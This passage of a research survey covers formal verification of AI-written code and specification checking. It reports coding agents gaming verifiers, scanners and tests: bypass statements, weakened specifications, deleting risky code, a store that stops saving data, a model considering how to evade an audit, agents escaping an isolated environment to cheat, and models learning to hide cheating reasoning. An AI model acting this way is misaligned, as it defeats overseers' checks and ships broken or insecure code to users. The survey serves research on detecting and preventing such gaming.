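Cryptographers call code that meets this rule "constant-time". Such code can still leak secrets through its running time if the model omits some timing differences. For example, some processors also take longer to do certain arithmetic when the numbers are large.

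Speculative execution is harder to model. A modern processor predicts which way a branch will go, runs ahead before the branch is decided, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. However, data it loaded while running ahead can remain in the cache, a small, fast memory near the processor, and a program on the same machine may be able to infer what was loaded by timing its own memory accesses. Researchers disclosed the first such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018.

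When Alice asks for Bob's invoice, the processor may guess that the ownership check will succeed and start working on the invoice before the check finishes. The service then correctly refuses her request. The proof is valid in a model that runs instructions in order, because in that model the service never reads the contents of Bob's invoice. On the real processor, however, traces of those contents may remain in the cache. Researchers have built models that include wrong guesses. Programmers can also insert instructions that stop the processor from running ahead, but those instructions slow the program down.

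### Linux's eBPF verifier

For more than a decade, Linux has checked untrusted code before running it. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the operating system's kernel, for example to filter network traffic or watch for intrusions. eBPF grew out of the packet-filter system that Necula and Lee compared with their proof-carrying filters. Linux runs its own static analyser, called the verifier, on every eBPF program instead of requiring a proof.

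The verifier uses a form of abstract interpretation that tracks the range of values each register can hold and any individual bits it can determine. If a register holds an even number below 8, for example, the range is [0, 6] and the last bit is known to be 0. The verifier accepts a memory access only if every value in the range is safe, and it rejects programs it can't show will finish. The kernel then compiles most accepted programs to machine code and runs them with its full privileges, so a flaw the verifier misses can give an attacker control of the machine.

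The verifier has had several such flaws, often in how it calculates ranges. If it computes a range of [0, 255] for a register that can hold 300, it will accept an access outside a 256-byte buffer. Researchers reported serious mistakes of this general kind in 2017, 2020 and 2021, and Manfred Paul used the 2020 one to take over a Linux machine at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. In 2018, Google's Project Zero used eBPF in one of the first demonstrations of Spectre, and the verifier now also examines some paths that a processor might take only after a wrong prediction. By the end of 2021, Linux's developers had changed the default settings so that ordinary users can't load eBPF programs, rather than relying on the verifier to contain them. The verifier still protects the system against mistakes by privileged users.

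Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying the Verifier*, set out to prove the range calculations right. For each operation, such as addition, the requirement is:

for every *x* in range *A* and every *y* in range *B*, *x* + *y* lies in the range that the verifier computes from *A* and *B*.

"Verifying the Verifier" describes a tool that turns the C code of the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier into logical formulas and uses an SMT solver to search for a counterexample. The tool checked 16 versions of Linux, from 4.14 to 5.19. It found new bugs in older versions and proved that the range calculations in the newest were sound.

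That proof didn't cover the whole verifier. To save time, the verifier skips any path it classifies as equivalent to one it has already checked. In 2023, Google's fuzzer Buzzer led to the discovery of a bug in this step that could make the verifier skip an unsafe path. The bug was present in version 5.19, whose range calculations had just been proved sound. The compilers that turn accepted programs into machine code are also part of the trusted base. Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues found 16 previously unknown bugs in five of these compilers while building a verified compiler for a sixth type of processor (*Specification and Verification in the Field*, 2020).

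Like other range-based analysers, the verifier also rejects many safe programs. Making it more precise would normally mean adding more trusted code to the kernel. Sun and Su (2025), in *Prove It to the Kernel*, propose splitting the work in a way closer to Necula and Lee's. When the verifier can't determine whether an access is safe, a program outside the kernel looks for a proof, and a small checker inside the kernel checks it. With this addition, Linux could accept most of the safe programs in their test set that it had previously rejected. The new checker and the code that formulates the question for the outside program both become part of the trusted base.

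## Which guarantees survive if the author was trained to pass the checks?

Linux's developers built the eBPF verifier to check programs whose authors might be attackers. Published miss rates for ordinary security scanners mostly come from an easier setting, in which the scanner's result did not affect the author. Coding agents are a harder case because companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, note that the usual score for code is whether it passes tests. The score can also be whether a scanner reports no flaws or a verifier accepts the code, and the trained model then tends to write whatever kind of code passed that check most often.

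### Why soundness doesn't depend on the author

To call a check sound is to claim that

for every program *P*, if the check accepts *P*, then *P* has the property.

The claim covers all programs, so it holds regardless of who wrote *P* or why. Suppose a sound analyser for memory errors accepts the invoice service. The copy then stays inside the 256 bytes of `record`, whether the author was a careful engineer, a model rewarded for avoiding that analyser's warnings, or an attacker trying to steal the invoices. Training can change which programs the author submits, but no program the analyser accepts can overflow the buffer. Proof-carrying code relies on the same reasoning, which is why Necula and Lee's kernel could run programs from untrusted sources.

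A scanner's miss rate describes only the code it was measured on. In the comparison by Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL missed 66% of the flawed programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks. Another author makes different mistakes, and one selected for passing CodeQL may make more of the mistakes that CodeQL misses.

### What selection does to the miss rate

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs and 200 of them are flawed. A scanner catches 60% of the flawed ones and raises no false alarms, so it flags 120 programs and passes 880. Of the programs that pass, 80 (about 9%) are flawed.

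The company now trains the agent further and rewards it whenever the scanner reports no flaws. The agent can increase its reward by writing fewer flaws or by writing flaws the scanner doesn't recognise, and the reward is the same either way. At one extreme, training could remove no flaws but lower the detection rate from 60% to 20%. At the other, it could remove two thirds of the flaws and leave the detection rate at 60%.

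| | Flawed | Flagged | Passed | Flawed among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 120 | 880 | 80 (9%) |
| Training only lowers detection | 200 | 40 | 960 | 160 (17%) |
| Training only removes flaws | 67 | 40 | 960 | 27 (3%) |

The company sees 40 alarms instead of 120 in both cases. But in one case a program that passes the scan is nearly twice as likely to be flawed as before, and in the other it is less than a third as likely.

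If *p* is the share of programs that are flawed and *r* is the share of those that the scanner catches, then, with no false alarms,

share of passed programs that are flawed = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

A sound check has *r* = 1 for the flaws it covers, so the share of passing programs with those flaws is 0 for any *p* below 1. If every program has such a flaw, none passes. Training can change *p* but not *r*.

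Selection can also happen without any training. Suppose the original agent rewrites each flagged program until the scanner finds nothing, and that each attempt is equally likely to be flawed. All 1,000 programs then pass, but about 91 are still flawed. That is far fewer than 200, so retrying is worthwhile, but running the scanner again would not reveal the remaining flaws because it misses all of them. Retrying helps least on tasks that the agent usually gets wrong. If 90% of its attempts at a task are flawed, 36% of attempts are flawed but pass and 10% are safe, so the agent ends up with a flawed program 78% of the time.

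The fall in detection from 60% to 20% is an assumption. To measure the actual change, researchers would have to train a model against a scanner and have people label the code it writes before and after training.

### Passing a scan by doing less

Some of the best evidence comes from methods for making language models write safer code. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) tested four of them in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. SVEN and SafeCoder retrain a model on examples of safe and unsafe code, and CodeGuard+ steers the model towards safer code as it writes. PromSec runs a scanner such as Bandit on each draft and has the model try again until the scanner reports nothing.

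Earlier studies had mostly measured security on one set of tasks and working code on another. Dai and colleagues measured both on the same programs, using three scanners. These are their results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, on 1,140 Python tasks:

| Share of programs | Model alone | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm from Bandit | 75% | 85% |
| No alarm from Bearer | 64% | 73% |
| No alarm from CodeQL | 99% | 99% |
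| Passes all functional tests | 51% | 32% |
| Passes all tests and all three scanners | 32% | 24% |

PromSec made alarms rarer, but it also reduced the share of programs that worked and had no alarms. To find out why, Dai and colleagues read some of the programs by another model, DeepSeek-Coder. On its own, that model had written 146 programs that worked but drew alarms. PromSec got rid of the alarms in 63 of these but broke the programs, in 58 cases by removing the risky code. SVEN did the same to 69 programs, 52 of them by removing code.

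The easiest way for code to obey a rule against bad events is to do less, as the invoice service does when it answers every request with an error. Soundness doesn't prevent this, so anyone who selects code for security has to check separately that it works. The models in this study were small or old, and a stronger one may well repair the code instead of deleting it.

Dai and colleagues also checked a sample of programs by hand, all from one small model retrained with SVEN. Of the 21 flawed programs they found, CodeQL caught 2, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. CodeQL's rate of about 10% is well below the 34% that Firouzi and Ghafari measured on GPT-4o's code, but the two studies used different tasks and models. Dai and colleagues did not hand-check code the model wrote before retraining, so it isn't clear whether SVEN made flaws harder to detect or CodeQL was already poor at finding them in these tasks.

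*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reports even larger gaps. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's programs secure, but only 15.5% worked and satisfied every analyser in the study. For SVEN the share fell from 66.3% to 7.0%, and for SafeCoder from 54.6% to 10.2%. The shares fell both because CodeQL missed flaws and because many programs didn't work. Between 37% and 60% of the programs didn't work, and the analysers were especially likely to rate those secure.

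Feedback from an analyser can inflate the score that analyser gives, as it did for Lunghi and colleagues, but Le and colleagues found no such inflation with CodeQL. Researchers still use CodeQL to compare methods, partly because it can grade many programs in the same way. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compares methods using 41 CodeQL rules, a second benchmark that adds another scanner, and a manual check of 40 programs. It describes the score as a proxy for security, not a guarantee.

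### Models that game a program verifier

A sound verifier misses no flaws covered by its theorem, so an author under pressure to pass has to exploit something the theorem leaves open. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) names two such openings: the specification gap and the gap between the assumed environment and the real one. Faults in the checker are a third.

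The specification is the easiest of these to exploit when the author writes it too. In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) had Meta's Llama 3.1 70B translate Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus. Translations that the verifier accepted became examples in later prompts. Three filters normally discarded suspicious translations, but the researchers also ran the system without filters on 100 programs. At first, a single translation contained a debugging statement that makes the verifier accept anything. It passed and became an example, and soon the model was using the statement in every program. After that statement was blocked, the model produced other exploits, such as trivial specifications. This happened without any retraining, because the model copied from translations the verifier had accepted.

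The same thing happens in AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly alters programs and an evaluation function scores the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used it for mathematics, reports that the system often gamed the evaluation function. In one case it redefined the length of a list. An AI critic caught many common loopholes before a run began, but new ones still often appeared during the run.

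*Re:Form* (2025) describes a model trained to write specifications for existing Dafny code. The reward depended on whether Dafny could prove that the code met the specification, and the model learned to write weak specifications that almost any code would meet. The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. If the reference has precondition *P* and postcondition *Q*, and the model's version has *P*′ and *Q*′, this requires

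*P* ⇒ *P*′ and *Q*′ ⇒ *Q*.

The model's specification must allow every input that the reference specification allows and guarantee at least as much about the result. An empty postcondition fails unless the reference postcondition is empty too. This check works only where someone has already written a good specification, and new programs rarely have one.

An AI model that translates a written argument into Lean, and revises the translation until Lean accepts it, can also weaken the statement. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a Lean version of an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Researchers found that one part of the Lean version needed a stronger assumption than the written proof, so it established a weaker result.

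Denying the author control over the specification helps only if the specification is good. For the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write Dafny programs for given specifications. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan then read some of the programs. One task had a postcondition that required only a non-negative result, and the model's program returned 0. Another task's specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. The verifier was right to accept both. Only the first would harm a user, because the second gives the correct answer, though the model learned little from writing it.

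Tan inspected only five problems, so the thesis doesn't show how much of the gain came from gaming. Tan then filtered out tasks that were too easy, had unfaithful specifications or gave away too much of the answer, and trained on the rest. The held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. Some of that difference must be due to the harder tasks.

### Making it unprofitable to change the question

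Ma and colleagues gave their models fixed specifications and told them to leave these unchanged. They audited every submission by comparing its specification with the original and looking for constructs that tell the verifier to assume something without proof. Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on one benchmark failed the audit, depending on model size, so the models broke these rules even before anyone rewarded them for passing the verifier.

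The training score combines the audit with the verifier's output. Let Ω be the weighted share of the required proof steps that a submission completes, from 0 to 1. A submission scores Ω, plus 2 if it verifies honestly, minus 1 if it changes the specification and minus 3 if it assumes what it should prove:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
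| Proof of a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| "Proof" that assumes part of its conclusion | −2 or less |

An honest failure always scores at least as well as a dishonest success. The researchers also count the required steps before the model starts, so it can't raise Ω by setting itself easy ones. With this score, the largest model's success rate on new Dafny tasks rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, and its audit failures fell to near zero. On a second benchmark, based on real Python projects, failures fell to 0.4% of submissions.

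Those low rates are more reassuring when they come from the comparison of specifications than from the search for forbidden constructs. The comparison is exact, so a low failure rate means that the model rarely changed the specification. The search uses a list, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is only as good as that list. Fewer alarms could mean that the model stopped cheating or that it found a way to cheat that isn't on the list. The scanner's 40 alarms are ambiguous in the same way.

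A specification that no program can satisfy can create pressure to cheat, because only cheating can earn the reward for passing. In one logged episode, the model worked out that its specification was impossible to meet and added an unproved assumption. The verifier accepted the result, but the audit penalised it. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

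### What happens when the specification holds

Lao and Trummer (2026), in *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V*, tested a fixed specification on a larger scale. Their AI agents write database engines specialised for particular queries, along with proofs in Verus. Before the agents start, a conventional program translates each query into a formal requirement that the engine return a result SQL permits for every valid database and every allowed setting of the query. The agents may choose any storage layout or algorithm, but they can't edit the requirement, and a separate process checks their proofs.

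The agents produced verified code for all 28 query templates. On average, the code ran 22 to 61 times as fast as the established engines DuckDB and Umbra, depending on the benchmark and the engine. Lao and Trummer also examined Bespoke OLAP, a system in which a language model writes similar code but has to pass only tests. They found that its code for 16 of the 28 templates gave wrong answers on valid inputs. Lao and Trummer developed one of the two systems they compared, but others can easily confirm a wrong answer. Both systems put their models under strong pressure to write fast code, but wrong answers got through only in the system that relied on tests.

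Users of GenDB-V still have to trust the formal definition of SQL, the translator, Verus, the compiler and the supporting software. The proofs also don't restrict how fast the code runs or how it achieves that speed. Lao and Trummer anticipated part of this problem and banned stored answers and precomputed totals. According to a blog post, *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026), the agents found other advantages, and some of their code exploits the way the benchmark's data generator numbers its rows. That code is correct on every database but especially fast on data from that generator. The post draws on an analysis by Thomas Neumann, who has an interest in the result because he is the researcher behind Umbra. The guarantee of correct answers held when the agents optimized for speed, but the speed measurements became a poorer guide to how the engine would perform on other data.

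Agents have also optimised lean-zip, the compression program with a proof that decompression restores the original data. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that Lean rechecked the proof after each change the agents made. No change that broke the proof could be accepted, so people didn't have to inspect every change to know that the program still restored the data. On a 212 MB set of files, lean-zip took 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a version in Rust. It used more memory, which the theorem doesn't restrict.

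### When the model of the world is wrong

Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that sped up a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a key and returns it when given the key. The new version handled six times as many operations per second and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored data. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each one on request.

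A proof would have prevented this only if it covered the right environment. Let *v*(*k*) be the value that the benchmark saves under key *k*. Suppose the requirement is that the store returns the last value saved under each key, and the proof assumes the benchmark's environment, where that value is always *v*(*k*). A program that just calculates *v*(*k*) then meets the requirement in every run the proof covers, without any error in the requirement or the proof. If the proof had to cover every value a customer might save, it would fail, because the program returns *v*(*k*) even when the customer saved something else.

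In the real case the requirements were incomplete too. Krentsel and colleagues admit they had not thought to require that a store keep what its users give it. They point out that fixing either problem would not have fixed the other.

A proof can also cover a different program from the one people will run. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, the agent had to repair a bug in a real Python project and separately write a small verified program that captured the correct behaviour. In the last evaluation of the training run, 87.2% of the small programs verified, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's own tests. The proof covered only the small program, so it guaranteed nothing about the repair.

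### Pressure on the checker

The false Lean proof of July and the range errors in eBPF's verifier show that a checker can be sound in theory and faulty in practice. A faulty checker has a miss rate, which may be tiny for honest authors because they would have to hit the fault by accident, but a model trained to win the checker's approval is rewarded for hitting it. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unprompted. The experiments with AlphaVerus suggest what could happen if a model once hit such a fault by accident and nobody filtered the results.

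An author whose code runs during a check may also be able to interfere with it. Krentsel and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which agents working on cybersecurity benchmarks broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised live systems in an attempt to cheat the evaluation. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore treats the agents' code as potentially hostile. The code runs without permission to read the expected answers or change the score, and the agent gets no credit if its code keeps the tests from running. Some tests are altered versions of public ones, so memorised answers don't help. The benchmark's developers also attacked their own graders during development.

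These measures make tests more reliable against an optimised author, but a program can still be wrong on an input that nobody tried.

### Optimisation and deliberate concealment

None of these cases requires an intent to plant a flaw. Tan's model was doing what had earned reward when it returned 0, and the wrong answer was a by-product. Krentsel and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases in which bad behaviour improves the score through a gap in the requirements or in the assumed environment. By that definition, an agent is reward hacking if it removes a lock because the program then runs faster, and the tests never exercise the case where two parts of the program interfere with each other without it. Simply forgetting the lock would be an ordinary bug.

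Their definition excludes cases where the evaluator fails to enforce a requirement, as when a scanner misses an injection vulnerability. This distinction is less useful for security, because training against a scanner can favour flaws that the scanner misses in the same way that it favours weak specifications.

In deliberate concealment, the flaw itself would be the author's goal, and the author would write it in a form that the check misses. Researchers would need more than an undetected flaw to demonstrate this. They would need further evidence, such as a model planting flaws more often when it expects nobody to look, or a flaw that serves some aim other than a higher score. The studies described here didn't test for deliberate concealment, so they are not evidence of whether coding agents do it. The closest case is the episode in which a model considered how to get past the audit, but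 the model did so openly, while trying to complete an impossible proof, and it had no apparent use for a flaw.

Ordinary training might still teach a model to hide things. Baker and others found that penalising a model for reasoning that reveals cheating teaches it to hide that reasoning. Ma and colleagues cite this finding as their reason for auditing the submitted program and ignoring the reasoning.

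A hostile author is a much harder test for a scanner than an optimised one, because the hostile author needs only one success. Suppose a scanner catches 99% of the ways to write some flaw, and the author can try 500 independent versions against a private copy of the scanner. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

If a sound check covers the flaw, the chance is 1 − 1⁵⁰⁰ = 0. The company can therefore rely on that one property without knowing what the author wanted. But it does need to know who chose the property, and whether the checker and its assumptions can withstand someone looking for a mistake in them.

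In the table, a careless author makes mistakes without regard to the check, an optimised author has been through training or retries that favour passing, and a hostile author wants a flaw to get through.

| Check | Careless author | Optimised author | Hostile author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound scanner | The measured miss rate, if the new code resembles the code in the measurement | Some evidence, if someone has measured the miss rate again on this author's code | Almost nothing, if the author can try the scanner first |
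| Tests | Good evidence about similar inputs | Good evidence, if the author can't predict the tests or interfere with them | Correct results on the inputs tried, if the tests run in isolation |
| Sound analyser or type system | No flaw of the kind it covers, if the tool is correct and its assumptions are true | The same, but the code may do less, so it also needs functional tests | The same, if the tool has no fault that the author can find |
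| Proof of a specification that the user controls | The specified property, if the assumed environment matches the real one | The same, but anything left unspecified may get worse | The same, if the checker is up to date and isolated from the author's code |
| Proof of a specification that the author wrote | Whatever the specification requires, which may omit something by mistake | Whatever it requires, which may be very little | Only what someone else has read in the specification and found worth having |

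## How can a specification be checked against what people want?

A verifier can prove that a program meets its specification. Proving that the specification matches what people want would require a precise statement of what they want. That statement would itself be a specification, and it could be wrong in the same ways as the first. Eventually a person has to confirm that it is right, or people have to agree to follow an independent source, such as a published standard.

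*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) describes the problem with sets. Let *U* be the set of programs the user would accept, and let ⟦*s*⟧ be the set of programs that satisfy a specification *s*. A verifier can often determine whether a program is in ⟦*s*⟧, but no tool can determine whether it is in *U*, because only the user knows what they want. A program that is in ⟦*s*⟧ but not in *U* passes the check even though the user would reject it. If *s* requires only memory safety, the memory-safe invoice service that sends Bob's invoice to Alice is such a program.

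The user's request often doesn't determine what the program should do either. Councilman and colleagues work with Ansible, a system that configures remote machines from a central computer called the controller. They asked six language models for a program to copy a file from one path to another. They meant a file already on the remote machine, but the request could also mean a file on the controller, and all six models wrote programs that copied it from there.

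The published methods therefore search for examples of a mismatch between the specification and what people want, or make a mismatch easier for a person to notice. They don't prove that the specification is right.

### Trying the specification on right and wrong answers

A postcondition should accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so one can test it on examples of both. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) did this for *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems. Their tool Post2Exe turns a postcondition written for the verifier Verus into an ordinary Rust program that accepts or rejects a given answer.

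One problem asks for the first and last positions of a target number in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the target is absent. For the list [5, 7, 7, 8] and the target 7, the right answer is [1, 2], because positions start at 0. The original specification also accepted [−9, −8]. In simplified form, its clauses were:

| Clause | Why [−9, −8] satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The answer has two entries | It has two |
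| If the target is absent, both entries are −1 | The target is present |
| If the first entry is −1, the target is absent | The first entry is −9 |
| If an entry is 0 or more, it is the correct position | Neither entry is 0 or more |

Each clause is reasonable, but the last three are conditional, and [−9, −8] meets none of their conditions. Xie and colleagues ruled it out by adding a clause that requires each entry to be −1 or at least 0.

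The researchers collected wrong answers by running deliberately broken versions of a correct program and by altering correct answers directly. The median problem had 2,610 wrong answers. Post2Exe could convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those accepted a wrong answer. Experts reviewed the other 152 by hand and found 13 more faults. Manual review was needed mostly because those postconditions make statements about unlimited ranges of values, which a program can't try one by one.

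The method depends on knowing which answers are wrong. VeriContest's correct programs had passed the contest websites' own tests, so the researchers had an independent source of right answers. The company with the invoice service has no such source. If it took its right answers from the flawed `get_invoice`, "Alice asks for invoice 1042 and receives Bob's invoice" would be counted as right, and someone who knows the business would have to mark it as wrong.

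### Planting faults in the code

Another way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose and check whether it still verifies. If it does, the specification may be too weak. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that makes 40 kinds of small change to Dafny programs, such as swapping `<` for `<=` or deleting a statement.

One example is a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. Its postcondition requires that if *x* is in the result, then *x* is in both arrays. Deleting the block that adds elements to the result makes the function always return an empty list, but Dafny still accepts it. Requiring that *x* is in the result exactly when it is in both arrays fixes the specification. The flaw in the original postcondition is easy to overlook. According to *Intent Formalization*, expert reviewers had labelled a model-written specification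 with the same flaw "strong".

Amaral and colleagues ran the tool on 794 real programs, read 284 of the changed versions that still verified, and found five weak specifications. Reading these versions takes time because many contain changes that don't affect what the program does, so even a perfect specification would accept them.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that work by also looking for an input on which the original and the changed program give different answers. If both programs verify and their answers differ, the specification must allow more than one answer. One method in the paper's data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462, but a version that always returns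 0 also verifies.

Their tool can also prove that a specification is strong, which they define as allowing exactly one answer for each permitted input. If *P* is the precondition and *Q* the postcondition, the main condition is

for every *x*, *y* and *y*′, if *P*(*x*), *Q*(*x*, *y*) and *Q*(*x*, *y*′), then *y* = *y*′.

Of 3,910 methods from two collections, 3,323 had weak specifications. In the larger collection, 70% of the single-method specifications labeled "strong" were weak. People assigned the 218 labels in the smaller collection and got 20 wrong, in 19 cases by calling a weak specification strong.

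A strong specification can still be wrong. For example, "The service returns the invoice with the requested number" is strong by this definition because it allows exactly one answer to each request, but it lets Alice read Bob's invoice. A weak specification may also be what people want, for instance when any of several routes to a destination is acceptable.

Planting faults also reveals little about behaviour the program never had. If `get_invoice` contained an ownership check, deleting it would show that a memory-safety specification doesn't require one, but the agent left the check out. The method works better when code behaves correctly in a way its specification doesn't require. Silva and colleagues cite an example from Fonseca and colleagues' study of verified distributed systems. IronFleet correctly ignored duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this, and the researchers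 could turn the feature off without breaking the proof.

### Tracing each clause to a requirement

Both methods can show that a specification is too weak without showing which of the user's wishes it omits. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, a system that records how the user's wishes correspond to parts of the specification. VeriSpecGen has a language model split a request into small requirements and write tests for each one. It then writes a Lean specification, ideally with a separate clause for each requirement.

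Suppose a user asks for the most frequent element of a list. The specification needs one clause requiring that the list isn't empty, one requiring that no element occurs more often than the answer, and one for breaking ties. In the list [1, 2], both numbers occur once, and the intended tie rule selects 1. If the specification also accepts 2, the test fails on the tie clause, and the model rewrites only that clause. Once all the tests pass, the model tries to create new tests that the specification fails.

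With Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, this raised the share of correct specifications on the VERINA benchmark from 59.0% to 86.6%. When the model judged and revised its own specifications without any tests, the share was 72.2%. For a smaller model, self-judgement gave slightly worse results than no revision.

VeriSpecGen has no access to the user, so a mistake in the list of requirements can go unnoticed. If the request is "return an invoice to a customer who has logged in" and the model's list omits the requirement that the invoice belong to that customer, no test will cover ownership, yet every clause will still trace to a requirement. The expected answers in the tests came from a program written by a model, so any misreading of the request in that program would also appear in the tests. When Lean's automated procedures could neither prove nor disprove that a specification passes a test,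 the verdict came from a language model.

### Asking the user

Councilman and colleagues want the user to confirm the specification directly, so they designed a formal language that resembles English. In their system, Astrogator, the request "Move the file at /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt" becomes:

```text
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The word "remote" specifies which machine holds the file, so a user who meant something else can notice. The language also hides details the user may not know. For example, the user can write "numpy", and a built-in knowledge base supplies each operating system's name for that package.

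Astrogator then checks programs against the query. In a test on 1,260 model-written programs for 21 tasks, it accepted 83% of the correct ones and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. Of the 70 incorrect programs it accepted, 49 were for the task of copying a file within the remote machine. Many programs copied the file from the controller instead, which gives the right result if the controller has an identical file. Astrogator lists such assumptions for the user to review, but nobody reviewed them in the test. The researchers also wrote the queries themselves, so the results don't show whether users would notice a wrong one. They expect the approach to suit specialised languages like Ansible better than C or Python, where a readable query language could hardly cover everything a program might do.

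Some evidence suggests that formal statements are harder to read than their designers think. *STL* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged systems from specifications in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts in formal methods were overconfident about this. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about a related notation, points out that the tool will check a property even if the user who wrote it misunderstands it, so nothing protects the user from the mistake. Astrogator's queries are much closer to English, so these findings may not apply to them.

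Users can also judge examples without reading a formula. *Intent Formalization* describes TiCoder, which has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If the request is for the shared elements of two lists, some candidates may return [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], while others return [2]. TiCoder asks the user whether [2, 2] is right and discards the candidates that contradict the answer. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

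For the invoice service, the question might be "Alice asks for Bob's invoice. Should she receive it?" Anyone in the billing department could answer that. But TiCoder would ask it only if at least one candidate refused the request. If every candidate left out the ownership check, they would all return the invoice, and TiCoder wouldn't ask.

### Reusable rules and independent authors

Some rules, such as the one against writing outside a buffer, can be set without asking the user. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system called CODE-AUGUR that finds rules only slightly more specific than these. When a model judges a piece of code secure, it must add assertions to the source code stating the conditions it relied on. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that violate the assertions.

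In GPSD, a program that reads data from satellite-navigation receivers, the system wrote an assertion that the number of visible satellites must be smaller than the size of the array that stores them. After the developers fixed an overflow in one function, the assertion showed that the fix was incomplete, because about ten other parts of the program still copied unchecked numbers into the same variable. The system has found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. Most of its rules are simple limits on sizes and positions. If the model interprets the code incorrectly, the assertion will contain the same error. A person also still has to decide which parts of the program an attacker could reach.

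A published standard can supply much more detailed rules. *Intent Formalization* describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate internet standards into a specialised language and a verified compiler turns the result into code that reads incoming messages. 3DGen has covered 20 message formats. The standards were written before the code, by people who had no interest in making the code pass, but the agents may still have misread them.

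When there is no standard, a company can at least have someone other than the code's author write the specification. Suppose the code's author forgets the ownership check 20% of the time and the specification's author forgets the ownership rule 10% of the time. The flaw gets through only if both forget, which happens 2% of the time if their mistakes are independent and 10% of the time if the specification's author forgets only when the code's author does too. Two language models may be closer to the second case, since all six models that Councilman and colleagues tested produced the same misinterpretation of the same request. Using a second model to write the specification may therefore be a weaker check than asking a person who knows the business.

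Agents can now write proofs for other people's specifications, so it is easy to have the proof and the specification written separately. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 agents the code and specifications for 1,007 VeriContest problems, translated into Lean, and did not let them change either. The agents proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. In May, the best model had completed about 14% of the benchmark's proofs on its first attempt.

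Checking the specifications was harder to automate, even though the team only had to confirm that each translation matched an existing specification. Tests could confirm 658 of the 1,007 translations. Agents reviewed 169 of the others one by one, but only a sample of 40 from another 178, and found no errors.

### The intent formalization programme

In *Intent Formalization*, published in March 2026, Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research argues that this work should be its own research field. He proposes a range of specifications to suit how much depends on the program. The option that takes the least effort is a few tests aimed at the points where a request is ambiguous. Next come conditions that a program checks while it runs, then specifications for machine-checked proof, and finally specialised languages from which tools generate the code.

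Lahiri presents the early results as promising, but not as a solution. For example, postconditions written by models caught only one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection of Java projects, though these included some that an established tool had missed.

He lists seven open problems. Researchers need to move from short functions to real systems, and to specify changes to existing code, which make up most programming. They need ways to choose the few questions most worth a user's time, and automatic measures of whether a specification is good. They also need better tools for specifications too complex to run as programs, better ways for people and AI to work on specifications together, and ways to fit this work into developers' daily routines. He calls for shared benchmarks, collaboration with researchers who study how people use computers, and sustained funding from industry as well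 as universities.

### Will anyone read the specification?

The programme relies on users as the final judges of what they meant. But many people now program by "vibe coding", describing what they want and accepting the result without reading it. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) argues that someone who clicks "accept all changes" for code will not carefully validate specifications, resolve ambiguities or judge failed checks. He expects the human to be the weakest part of any process that is not fully automatic, and gives Astrogator as an example.

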